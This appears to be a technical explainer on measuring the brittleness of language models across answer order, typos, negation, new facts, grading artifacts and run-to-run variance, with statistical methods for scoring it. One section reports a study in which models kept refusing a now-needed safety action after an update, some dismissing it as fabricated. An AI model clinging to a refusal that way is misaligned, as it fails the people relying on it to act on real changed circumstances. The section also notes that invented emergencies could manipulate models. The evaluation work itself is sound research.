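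Across 13 models and five real tests, the new format cut the variance in accuracy between arrangements to about a third on average. It made almost no difference on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options, and it did not remove the models' preferences for certain positions. With dashes, Phi-4 scored 53% on MMLU-Pro in the original order and 34% in the worst arrangement. The average for gpt-oss-20b on CommonsenseQA fell from 83% to 72%, although Nowak and colleagues describe the overall loss of accuracy as minimal. Much of that model's drop was probably the loss of an unfair advantage, because it lost only 2 points in the original arrangement.

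### How large the effect is now

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest recent comparison by answer position. It reports tests of eight models on MMLU with the right answer always at A, always at B, always at C or always at D. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions for six of the models. "Step by step" means that the prompt asked the model to reason before answering. None of the models used a built-in thinking mode.

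| Model | English, direct answer | English, direct answer after five examples | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
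| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

In English, reasoning step by step narrowed the gap for most models, but DeepSeek-V3.2's gap rose from 1.6 to 3.4 points and GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6. With this kind of prompt, the larger models' gaps were between 1.5 and 3.6 points, close to the 2.3-point gap between A and D among exam applicants in Colombia. Larger models usually had smaller gaps, but Qwen3-235B did worse than Qwen3-32B when answering directly, and GPT-5.2's gap rose to 8.1 points when the prompt included five examples with reasoning.

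The gaps were often larger in other languages. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic. Smaller gaps of 2 or 3 points in these languages are less certain, because each position had only 1,425 questions. With thinking mode on, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored almost the same in every position. Li and colleagues kept the letters in alphabetical order, so their results cannot show whether the models preferred certain letters or certain positions.

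Individual answers can be unstable even when the accuracy gap is small. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave newer models 1,700 difficult questions on graduate-level subjects and law, with 4 to 32 options each. The options appeared in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders, and each option kept its label when it moved. Six language models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged between about 56% and 72% accuracy. Each model's accuracy varied by only 1.1 to 2.6 points across the eight orders.

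Reversing the options changed GPT-6.1-sol's choice on 170 questions, or 10%. It switched from right to wrong on 56 questions, from wrong to right on 62, and from one wrong answer to another on 52, so its score rose by only six questions. GLM-5.3-Flash changed its choice on 620 questions, or 36%, and its score rose by 26.

Some of those changes would have happened without any reordering. To measure how many, Song and colleagues also asked every question eight times in the original order. The comparison is clearest for Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing a reply, and 12 models that imitate it. On repeated questions, the imitations chose the same option between 91.9% and 100% of the time. When the order changed, they gave at least one wrong answer to between 23% and 64% of the questions they had first answered correctly, which randomness cannot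 explain. The six language models were less consistent than Jev on repeated questions, so ordinary variation accounts for more of their changes. They also ran with little reasoning, and more reasoning might have made their answers steadier.

The effect is largest on questions that are hard for the model. Across the models and tests that Ok and colleagues studied, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). Answers changed mostly when the two leading options had similar probabilities, which fits what Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had suspected.

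Models can also favor certain positions when a question calls for judgment and has no right answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose among five responses to international crises and shuffled the responses on every run. A Claude model chose the first response 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if order had no effect. With 29,580 answers, chance is not a plausible explanation, but a test with a few hundred answers would probably have missed the effect.

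## Checking that the model notices a real change of meaning

Since a program that always answers "A" passes every typo test, stability alone is a poor target. A better test gives each question two variants, one that keeps the meaning and one that moves the right answer. The model passes only if it answers all three versions correctly. For example:

- **Original:** Which is heavier, (A) 3 kg of rice or (B) 5 kg of flour?
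- **Same meaning:** Which is haevier, (A) 3 kg of rice or (B) 5 kg of flour?
- **Changed meaning:** Which is heavier, (A) 7 kg of rice or (B) 5 kg of flour?

The table compares three imaginary models on many questions like this one, where A is the right answer to half of the original questions. The careful model is right 95% of the time on each version, and its errors are independent.

| Model | Same answer after the typo | Average accuracy | Passes all three |
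|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90.5% | 95% | 85.7% |
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Picks A or B at random | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |

A model that always picks the same letter scores higher on stability than a careful model, and average accuracy cannot distinguish it from random guessing. It always fails the paired test, because no single letter can be right both before and after the meaning changes. Random guessing still scores 12.5% (0.5³) on this test with two options, but only 1.6% (0.25³) with four.

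A model that fails on every typo and one that misses every change of meaning both have a pass rate of zero, so a tester should also report the results for each kind of variant to show which fault a model has. The typo edit and the meaning edit should be about the same size. Otherwise a model could do well by changing its answer whenever much of the text is different.

### Making edits that move the right answer

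Small edits are best because they leave few other explanations for a wrong answer.

| Edit | Original | Changed version | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Which is a prime number, 7 or 9? | Which is not a prime number, 7 or 9? | 7 becomes 9 |
| Number | A baker fills 5 boxes with 12 rolls each. How many rolls is that? | A baker fills 6 boxes with 12 rolls each. How many rolls is that? | 60 becomes 72 |
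| Condition | Delivery costs $4 on orders under $50. What is the total for a $45 order? | Delivery costs $4 on orders over $50. What is the total for a $45 order? | $49 becomes $45 |
| List | Is apple in the set {pear, plum, apple, raspberry}? | Is apple in the set {pear, plum, raspberry}? | Yes becomes no |

For numbers and lists, a short program can work out the new answer, so an LLM judge is unnecessary. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven older models more than 60 million questions about lists. The models were right 98.6% of the time on average. They wrongly answered "yes" slightly more often when the missing item belonged to the same set as the listed items, such as clubs in a list of the other three card suits (1.16% of questions), than when it came from a different set (0.75%).

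Negation needs more care. Adding "not" to a question with two options makes the other option right, but with four options it usually leaves three right answers. The same scenario can also support different conclusions depending on how "not" treats missing information, as *Not What You Meant* (2026) points out. If a timetable lists no Sunday train, there isn't one, but a patient whose medical record lists no allergies may still have one. The prompt has to make clear whether missing information means "no" or "unknown".

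The form of the negation matters too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy when a prefix such as "un-" replaced the word "not", although the content was the same. A tester should try several forms of negation and ask someone who hasn't seen the original or the intended answer to solve the changed version.

### Repeating the old answer after "not"

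In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six tests. They checked that each new question was grammatical and unambiguous, then looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly before the change. The eight models repeated the old answer in 37% to 71% of these cases. For example, a model might reply "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

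The models were more likely to repeat their original answer when they were more confident in it, so knowing the capital of Spain did not help them avoid answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" But that is a strange question, and some people would take the "not" for a mistake and answer "Madrid" too, so the human baseline may be well above zero.

A model can also change its answer without understanding the negation. Yoon and colleagues found that models often default to the same replacement answer. A model that always replies "Paris" when asked which city is not a country's capital will be right for Spain but wrong for France. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53% of cases when its default replacement differed from the original answer, but in only 34% when the two were the same. A test should therefore include many different original answers.

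### The audit of "should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, applied a similar idea to ethical advice. They gave 23 models 14 dilemmas, each with a proposal worded in four ways, or frames, and asked whether the model agreed with the proposal. They collected 30 replies for each combination of model, dilemma and frame, and left out any that a program could not read.

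In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability. Agreeing that he should rob a store seems to support the robbery, and so does disagreeing that he should not. To compare the frames, Elkins and Chun put the replies on a common scale, where 1 means support for the action and 0 means no support. The table shows the robbery wording, the reply that counts as 1, and the average support over all 14 dilemmas.

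| Proposal | Counts as support | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store to pay for the surgery. | Agree | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery. | Disagree | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store. | Agree | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store. | Disagree | 49% | 61% | 97% |

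For each model and dilemma, the variation index is the gap between the frames with the most and the least support:

$$\text{index} = \max_f P(f) - \min_f P(f)$$

Here *P(f)* is the share of replies that support the action under frame *f*. A model with 20%, 30%, 50% and 90% support under four frames would have an index of 0.7. The index averaged 0.52 overall, 0.36 for both groups of commercial models and 0.81 for the small open models.

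The index cannot show that models attend to "rob the store" and ignore "not", which is how Elkins and Chun interpret the high support under negation. A model that always replied "disagree" would get 0% support in the "should" frames and 100% in the "should not" frames, which gives the maximum index of 1. A model that always agreed would also have an index of 1. OLMo 3 7B had an average index of 1.00, which is what a constant reply would produce.

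Without the conversion, the small open models agreed with "should" 29% of the time and with "should not" 20%. A model that ignored "not" would agree equally often with both, and one that habitually disagreed would rarely agree with either. Because the models already opposed most of the actions, both explanations would lead to nearly the same numbers.

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, a follow-up to their earlier work, Elkins and Chun (2026) audited 16 models and found evidence that models don't simply overlook "not". In the robbery dilemma, US commercial models agreed with "should rob" 40% of the time and with "should not rob" 2% of the time. The second figure would have been about 40% if the models had ignored "not", and about 60% if they had understood the proposal and held a steady view.

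Many of these models may have written "disagree" to express disapproval of the robbery. The prompt did not specify what they should agree with, and they had to give their verdict before their reasons. Two people read 198 of the replies in full. On the common scale, 102 of them counted as support for the action, but 39 of those did not really support it, and 25 argued against it. The problem was worst in the last frame, which tells the parents not to save their daughter and so changes more than the polarity of the sentence.

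People do not seem to share the models' tendency to favor "yes" or "no" regardless of how a question is worded. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 474 people. Most of the models leaned toward "no" in moral dilemmas and therefore reversed their advice when the question was reworded, while the people did not. Both preferred inaction to action, the models more strongly. However, people do respond differently to "forbid" and "not allow", and neither audit tested its four frames on people, so we don't know what index people would get.

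The average of 0.52 is good evidence that one wording is not enough to establish a model's moral views. As a measure of failure to understand negation, it is too high by an unknown amount. Proposals with obvious answers would separate the explanations better than dilemmas do:

| Model | A surgeon should wash her hands | A surgeon should not wash her hands | A surgeon should operate drunk | A surgeon should not operate drunk |
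|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the negation | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Ignores "not" | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Always disagrees | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Always agrees | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |

Models also tend to agree with the statements they are given. Lin cites a study in which models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

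### New facts that change the safe choice

A new fact can also change the meaning. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) gives the example of a process that is writing heavily to a file server, apparently as part of a scheduled archiving job, so the sensible choice is to log it and wait. Then an update reports that the process has overwritten thousands of files and added ".locked" to their names, as ransomware does, so the right choice is now to stop it immediately.

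Choi and Kwon had a language model write updates for 351 multiple-choice questions from PacifAIst, a safety test, and 200 commonsense questions. They tested 12 models on the questions with and without the updates. Their failure rate is

$$\frac{\text{questions where the model keeps its old answer after the update}}{\text{questions it answered correctly before the update}}$$

The failure rate averaged 32.4% on the safety questions and 15.1% on the commonsense ones. It excludes questions that a model originally got wrong, and it doesn't count a switch to a different wrong answer as a failure. These omissions make little difference overall, since the models chose the new right answer on about 68% of all the updated safety questions.

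All 12 models failed more often on the safety questions than on the commonsense questions, but the gap varied widely. Qwen3-32B failed on 16.2% of safety questions and 15.4% of commonsense questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 43.8% and 15.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B on 77.6% and 21.8%.

Some of the gap may come from the questions. The commonsense updates had to clearly support exactly one answer, while the safety updates could leave some ethical ambiguity. Clear updates are easier to follow, so this difference should have lowered the commonsense failure rate, not raised it as Choi and Kwon argue. Two people checked 88 of the safety updates, and 83 passed. The checkers saw the intended answer and only had to judge whether it was plausibly the best. That is easier than choosing it unprompted, so the check does not provide a human baseline.

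The models usually noticed the updates. Choi and Kwon used an LLM judge to classify written explanations of 121 failures by 11 models. For ten of the models, every explanation acknowledged the new facts. Across all 11, about three-quarters of the explanations rejected the required kind of action regardless of the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the update as fabricated or manipulative in 67% of its 21 explanations, compared with 3% for nine other models combined.

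Keeping the old answer is semantic brittleness by the definition used here, even when the model has read the update. But a model is sometimes right to distrust an update, because an attacker could invent an emergency to get it to do something harmful. Choi and Kwon acknowledge that a model that accepts updates more readily may also be easier to manipulate. Testers could reduce this problem by writing the new fact into the scenario itself, so it doesn't look like a message from someone else.

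### Mathematics problems that need a different method

Changing a number in a mathematics problem usually leaves the method intact, so a model that has memorized the method can still solve it, but changing a condition can make the method wrong. For example, five people can sit in a row in 5! = 120 ways, but around a round table there are only 4! = 24 arrangements if rotations count as the same. A model that answers 120 for the round table has treated it as the familiar row problem and missed the changed condition.

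*MATH-Perturb* (2025) applied both kinds of change to 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The simple changes served as a control, while the hard ones made the original method unsuitable. All the models did worse on the hard versions. Many of the errors came from applying a memorized technique without checking whether it still fit, so greater difficulty alone doesn't fully explain the lower scores. Showing a model the original problem and its solution could lead to more of these errors. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the test design is now more useful than the scores.

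Some changes leave a problem with no answer, and the right response is to point this out. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made unanswerable versions of 100 school-level word problems and tested four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models reliably objected when essential information was missing or the problem cited made-up evidence. When the premise was impossible, as it would be if a baker sold 15 of her 12 rolls, all four tended to calculate an answer anyway.

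## Ruling out errors of the test itself

Suppose a model replies "A" to the question about the whale and the shark, and "Whale" after someone adds a typo. Both replies are right, but a scoring program that accepts only letters will mark the second wrong and count a flip. A stable model can look brittle in four main ways.

| Source of error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Strict grading | The program looks for "A" and the model writes "Whale". | Read the replies that the program marked wrong. |
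| Scoring by probability | The program compares "A" with "B" when the model is about to write "The". | Add up the probabilities of the permitted answers. |
| Variation between runs | The answer also changes when nobody changes the prompt. | Repeat the unchanged prompt. |
| Software settings | A limit on length cuts off the reply before the answer. | Keep the settings fixed and report them. |

### Scoring without a reply

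Many tests take the answer from the model's probabilities for the next token instead of letting the model write one. The software keeps only the probabilities of the permitted answers and scales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model is about to write "The answer is B". It gives "The" 96%, "A" 0.03% and "B" 0.01%. After scaling, A has 75% and B has 25%, so the software records a clear preference for A. If a change of wording then made the model start with the letter, the software would record a switch from A to B, even though the model would have written B as its answer both times.

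Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found an extreme case. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was a letter. The five numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10<sup>−15</sup>, but the software computed a forecast from them anyway. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts predicted a reader's success no better than chance. The forecasts improved when Guo and colleagues began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about".

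Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers before scaling, and treat a typical total below one half as a warning. Scores can still be useful when the total is low, since in another of their tests the scaled scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. They also cite work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which accuracy shifted by up to 11% depending on how the software handled the space before the answer letter.

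### The case that brittleness is an artifact

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that grading errors account for much of the brittleness in earlier studies. They tested seven models: four small open ones, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions came from six tests, three multiple-choice and three free-form. For each test, they used 12 templates to vary the instructions and layout around the question. Some templates labeled the options with letters and others with numbers, and several asked for a set phrase such as "I have chosen option [choice]". They ran the models without random sampling.

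Hua and colleagues scored the results in two ways. The older method compared option probabilities for the multiple-choice tests and used text rules for two of the free-form tests. The newer method gave the question, the correct answer and the model's full reply to an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the older scoring ranged from 25%, no better than guessing, to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Changing the template could hardly have erased Gemma-2's knowledge of science, so the older scoring software was probably searching for the answer letter in the wrong place.

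The ranking of the models also became more consistent across templates. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means two templates put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For the first three tests, this average covers only the four open models. The last column comes from a separate check in which three students graded one model's replies to 50 questions per test under all 12 templates.

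| Test | Rank agreement, older scoring | Rank agreement, LLM judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have "minimal impact" on whether an answer is correct. Their evidence supports this for average scores but not for individual answers. Across all six tests, only 73% of the questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, barely half were. The averages held steady because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right canceled out.

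The remaining 27% also needs careful interpretation, because each question had 12 chances to produce a different result. The students' grades agreed across templates with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, which implies that, on average, two templates disagreed on at most about 9% of the questions. Some of those disagreements may have had other causes. Hua and colleagues did not repeat any template unchanged, and their MATH templates came with different worked examples.

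The study also gives little evidence about typos or the order of options, since Hua and colleagues changed only the text around the question. Faghih and colleagues, who reworded the questions themselves, still found flips when they graded by meaning. Hua and colleagues do show that large swings in average accuracy are suspect if nobody has read the replies. This also applies to older models such as Llama-2-7B, for which grading with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%.

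### Choosing a grader

Fixed rules can also grade replies. The rules for MATH recognized different ways of writing the same expression, and their rankings were as stable as those of the language model judge. As a compromise, *Promptception* (2025) parsed the clear replies with a text rule and sent only the rest to a language model, which takes less computation than sending every reply.

A model used as a judge can also add variation. The standard deviation of Gemini's accuracy across templates on ARC-Challenge was 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini did. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses, using two prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini's majority choice was the same under both prompts for 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for 7. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better response is harder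 than comparing a reply with a known answer. Still, a tester should give the judge the correct answer and use the same judge prompt for every variant.

### One character between examples

Many tests begin with worked examples, which are usually on separate lines. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the line break between examples with other characters, such as "#", "&" or "?", and changed nothing else. They tried 30 separators, including the line break. The table gives the difference in percentage points between the best and worst separators.

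| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 29.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 40.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 16.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

Su and colleagues could move any model in their ranking to first place on MMLU by choosing the right separator. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same test ranged from 33.0% with "?" to 78.6% with "@".

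These gaps are between the best and worst separators, and most separators gave results much closer together. Only three of the 30 took GPT-4o below 65%. More importantly, Su and colleagues scored the open models by probability and GPT-4o's replies with a text rule, and did not grade any answers by meaning. They had to write the text rule themselves because the software's standard rule misread the replies. A strange separator may well change how a model begins its reply, and both methods would then count a right answer as wrong.

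Telling the model which separator to expect greatly improved accuracy in some cases, raising Llama 3.1 70B's average on CommonsenseQA from 52.2% to 77.8%. The model evidently knew enough to answer many of the questions it had seemed to get wrong. It remains unclear whether the separator had confused the model or only caused correct answers to be scored as wrong. Repeating the experiment with graded replies would help show which.

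### Twenty-six ways to run the same test

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) studied the settings of evaluation software more broadly, giving 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 set-ups. In 24 of these, the model wrote its answer, with each set-up using one of four prompt formats and one of six orders of the options. The other two set-ups scored the options by probability. The model gemma4-31b, which ranked first under the standard set-up, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the set-up. Four different models came first in at least one set-up, but two of them did so only once, by margins of one and three questions.

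Parupudi also changed one setting at a time and counted the questions that a model answered correctly every time. The average was 60% across all six orders of the options, 40% across the four prompt formats, and 31% across written answers and probability scoring.

Some of these results reflect flaws in the test rather than brittleness. The software cut off each written reply after eight tokens and marked it wrong if it found no answer by then, so a model that began by restating the question would fail. For lettered options, the software converted the reply to capitals and looked for a stand-alone A, B, C or D, so it could mistake the "a" in "a whale" for choice A. The two set-ups with probability scoring were a different task because they did not show the model the list of options.

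The results for numbered options look especially suspicious. With the options labeled 1 to 4, no model scored above 63%, while the best score with plain letters was 89%. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU was nearly the same with letters (67.2%) as with numbers (65.8%). The two studies used different models and prompts, but unreadable replies probably explain much of the gap. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work. With plain letters, where the replies seem to have been readable, gemma4-31b's accuracy stayed between 87.3% and 88.6% across all six orders.

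### The same prompt ten times

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported study from Washington State University, shows how easily ordinary variation between runs can be misread. The researchers asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research articles was true or false. They sent the same prompt ten times per hypothesis, first to GPT-3.5 in 2024 and then to GPT-5 mini in 2025.

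| Ten replies to the same prompt | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| All wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some right, some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

Washington State University's press release *AI gets a D* reported, as a finding about inconsistency, that ChatGPT was consistently accurate on only 73% of the statements. ChatGPT gave the same wrong answer every time on about half of the other 27%, so 27% is not the share on which its answers varied. It tended to call everything true and was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported.

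The 13.2% figure counts any change across ten tries, so it is too high to subtract in a brittleness test that compares only two replies, one to the original and one to a variant. The published figures suggest that two identical runs of GPT-5 mini would have disagreed on roughly 3% to 7% of the hypotheses.

Variation is smaller at temperature 0. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions at that setting. Repeating the same command changed the correctness of 1.3% of answers, and changing the hardware or serving software changed 2.4% to 2.8%. Average accuracy moved by less than 0.15 points each time. Reasoning models can vary much more because they generate many more tokens, over which a small early difference can grow. Kübler and colleagues cite accuracy differences of up to 9% from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical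 Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which ran the same models in 12 hardware and software set-ups.

A tester cannot take these rates from another study. Fu and colleagues found that rounding shifts token probabilities by similar amounts in different models, but its effect on the answers depends on how often a model's most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities and on how long its replies are.

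### A control procedure

The following steps deal with all four sources of error:

1. Fix the model version, temperature, template, separator, length limit, software and hardware, and report them.
2. Run every question twice in its original form and once with the change. Mix the three kinds of run together, so that a busy server affects them equally.
3. Grade the full replies by meaning. Count unreadable and cut-off replies separately, and have a person check a sample that includes answers marked wrong.
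4. Subtract the flip rate between the two original runs from the flip rate between the first original run and the changed version.
5. Test whether the flips go mainly in one direction, using McNemar's test.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares two sets of right-or-wrong results on the same questions. It ignores questions with the same result both times. If *b* answers went from right to wrong and *c* went from wrong to right, the statistic is

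$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the change has no effect on accuracy, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. With few flips, it is better to calculate the probability of such an uneven split directly from the binomial distribution, as Kübler and colleagues do. They test only for losses, but typos occasionally raise scores, so a test in both directions is safer here.

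Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions and then repeats them with typos. The invented results are:

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos |
|---|---|---|
| **Right originally** | 740 | 60 |
| **Wrong originally** | 30 | 170 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, and 90 answers (9%) flip, 60 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Between the two original runs, 30 answers (3%) flip, so the typos account for about 6 percentage points of the flips. McNemar's statistic is (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 0.2% of the time. A tester who treated the two accuracy figures as coming from separate sets of questions would get a probability of about 10% and might wrongly dismiss the loss.

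McNemar's test can also miss brittleness completely. If 45 answers had changed from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, the statistic would be 0, although the model would have flipped just as often. Kübler and colleagues see no principled way to test the number of flips, because some occur even when nothing has changed. In a typo test, the second run of the original questions shows how often that happens. If typos had no effect, a question would be as likely to flip in the typo run as in that second run.

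The same formula works on a different pair of counts. Suppose 15 of the 1,000 questions flipped in both the repeat and the typo run, 15 flipped only in the repeat, and 75 flipped only in the typo run. The statistic is (75 − 15)² / 90 = 40, a value that would almost never occur by chance.

Both tests need one pair of results per question. Entering five typo versions of the same question separately would make the result look more certain than it is, because the versions are not independent. With several versions, a tester can average the results for each question and use a permutation test, which Kübler and colleagues describe for scores that are not simply right or wrong. This test randomly swaps the original and changed scores within questions many times and counts how often a difference as large as the observed one appears.

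## Computing a score for brittleness

The graded results of a brittleness test form a table with a row for each question and a column for each variant. The invented example below has four questions and four variants, the first of which is the original wording. A 1 marks a right answer and a 0 marks a wrong one.

| Question | Original | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
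| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Accuracy** | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Average accuracy shows no problem, because the model scores 50% on the original wording and 50% across the three changed variants. Six other measures computed from the same table give different results.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
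|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Accuracy in the original wording minus accuracy in a variant | −25, 25 and 0 points |
| Range | Accuracy in the best column minus accuracy in the worst | 50 points |
| Flip rate | Share of questions whose correctness differs between two variants | 25%, 25% and 0%, compared with the original |
| Best-case accuracy | Share of questions right in at least one variant | 75% |
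| Strict accuracy | Share of questions right in every variant | 25% |
| Brittleness score | Share of the total variance in correctness that comes from variants of the same question | 0.375 |

The accuracy drop and the range make sense only if each column represents the same kind of change in every row, such as deleted stop words. If each question has its own set of paraphrases, "variant 3" is a different change for each question, but the last three measures still work.

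Scoring brittleness by the drop in accuracy can also make a weak model look robust, because accuracy that starts near the level of guessing has little room to fall. When Kostić and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on MMLU fell 9.3 points from 80.0%. Llama 3.2 1B's fell only 0.9 points from 25.7%, which is about the level of guessing.

### Splitting the variance

The brittleness score needs a short derivation. Let *y<sub>ij</sub>* be the 1 or 0 for question *i* in variant *j*, *p<sub>i</sub>* the share of variants in which question *i* is right, and *p̄* the average of the whole table. The distance of any cell from the overall average is the sum of two distances:

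$$y_{ij}-\bar{p} = (p_i-\bar{p}) + (y_{ij}-p_i)$$

The first part tells how easy the question is compared with the others, and the second how this variant compares with the rest of its row. The total variance *V* is the average squared distance over all cells. Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, 2(*p<sub>i</sub>* − *p̄*)(*y<sub>ij</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>*). Within a row, the first factor of the cross term is constant and the second adds up to zero, because distances from an average always cancel out. So the cross term disappears, and for *N* questions

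$$V = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2}_{V_{\text{item}}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{V_{\text{prompt}}}$$

The second term has this simple form because every cell is 1 or 0. In each row, a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the cells are 1s, which lie 1 − *p<sub>i</sub>* above the row's average, and the rest are 0s, which lie *p<sub>i</sub>* below it. The average squared distance is therefore *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). For the same reason, *V* equals *p̄*(1 − *p̄*).

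In the example, the rows average 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the overall average is 0.5:

$$V_{\text{item}} = \frac{0.25+0.0625+0.0625+0.25}{4} = 0.156 \qquad V_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{0+0.1875+0.1875+0}{4} = 0.094$$

They add up to 0.25, as they should, and the brittleness score is

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}} = \frac{0.094}{0.25} = 0.375$$

*V*<sub>prompt</sub> also equals half the probability that two variants of a question, drawn independently at random, differ in correctness. Here that probability is about 19%.

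Romanou and colleagues, who define the score this way, add up the variances from several tests before dividing, so a test with more total variance counts for more. Suppose a model has a *V*<sub>prompt</sub> of 0.05 out of a total variance of 0.25 on one test, and 0.04 out of 0.05 on another. Its combined score is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, although its scores on the two tests average 0.50.

### Drops in Brittlebench

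The October 2026 version of Brittlebench applies 15 kinds of change, in four groups, to six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, GPQA, MathQA and LogiQA.

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted stop words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, inserted runs of one to ten spaces |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
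| Additions | A persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrases | Synonyms, a new sentence structure, free rewording |

The main experiment covers eight models. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature 0. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with a different setting. The next table shows the largest drop in each group when the prompt had no worked examples, in percentage points averaged over the six tests.

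| Model | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
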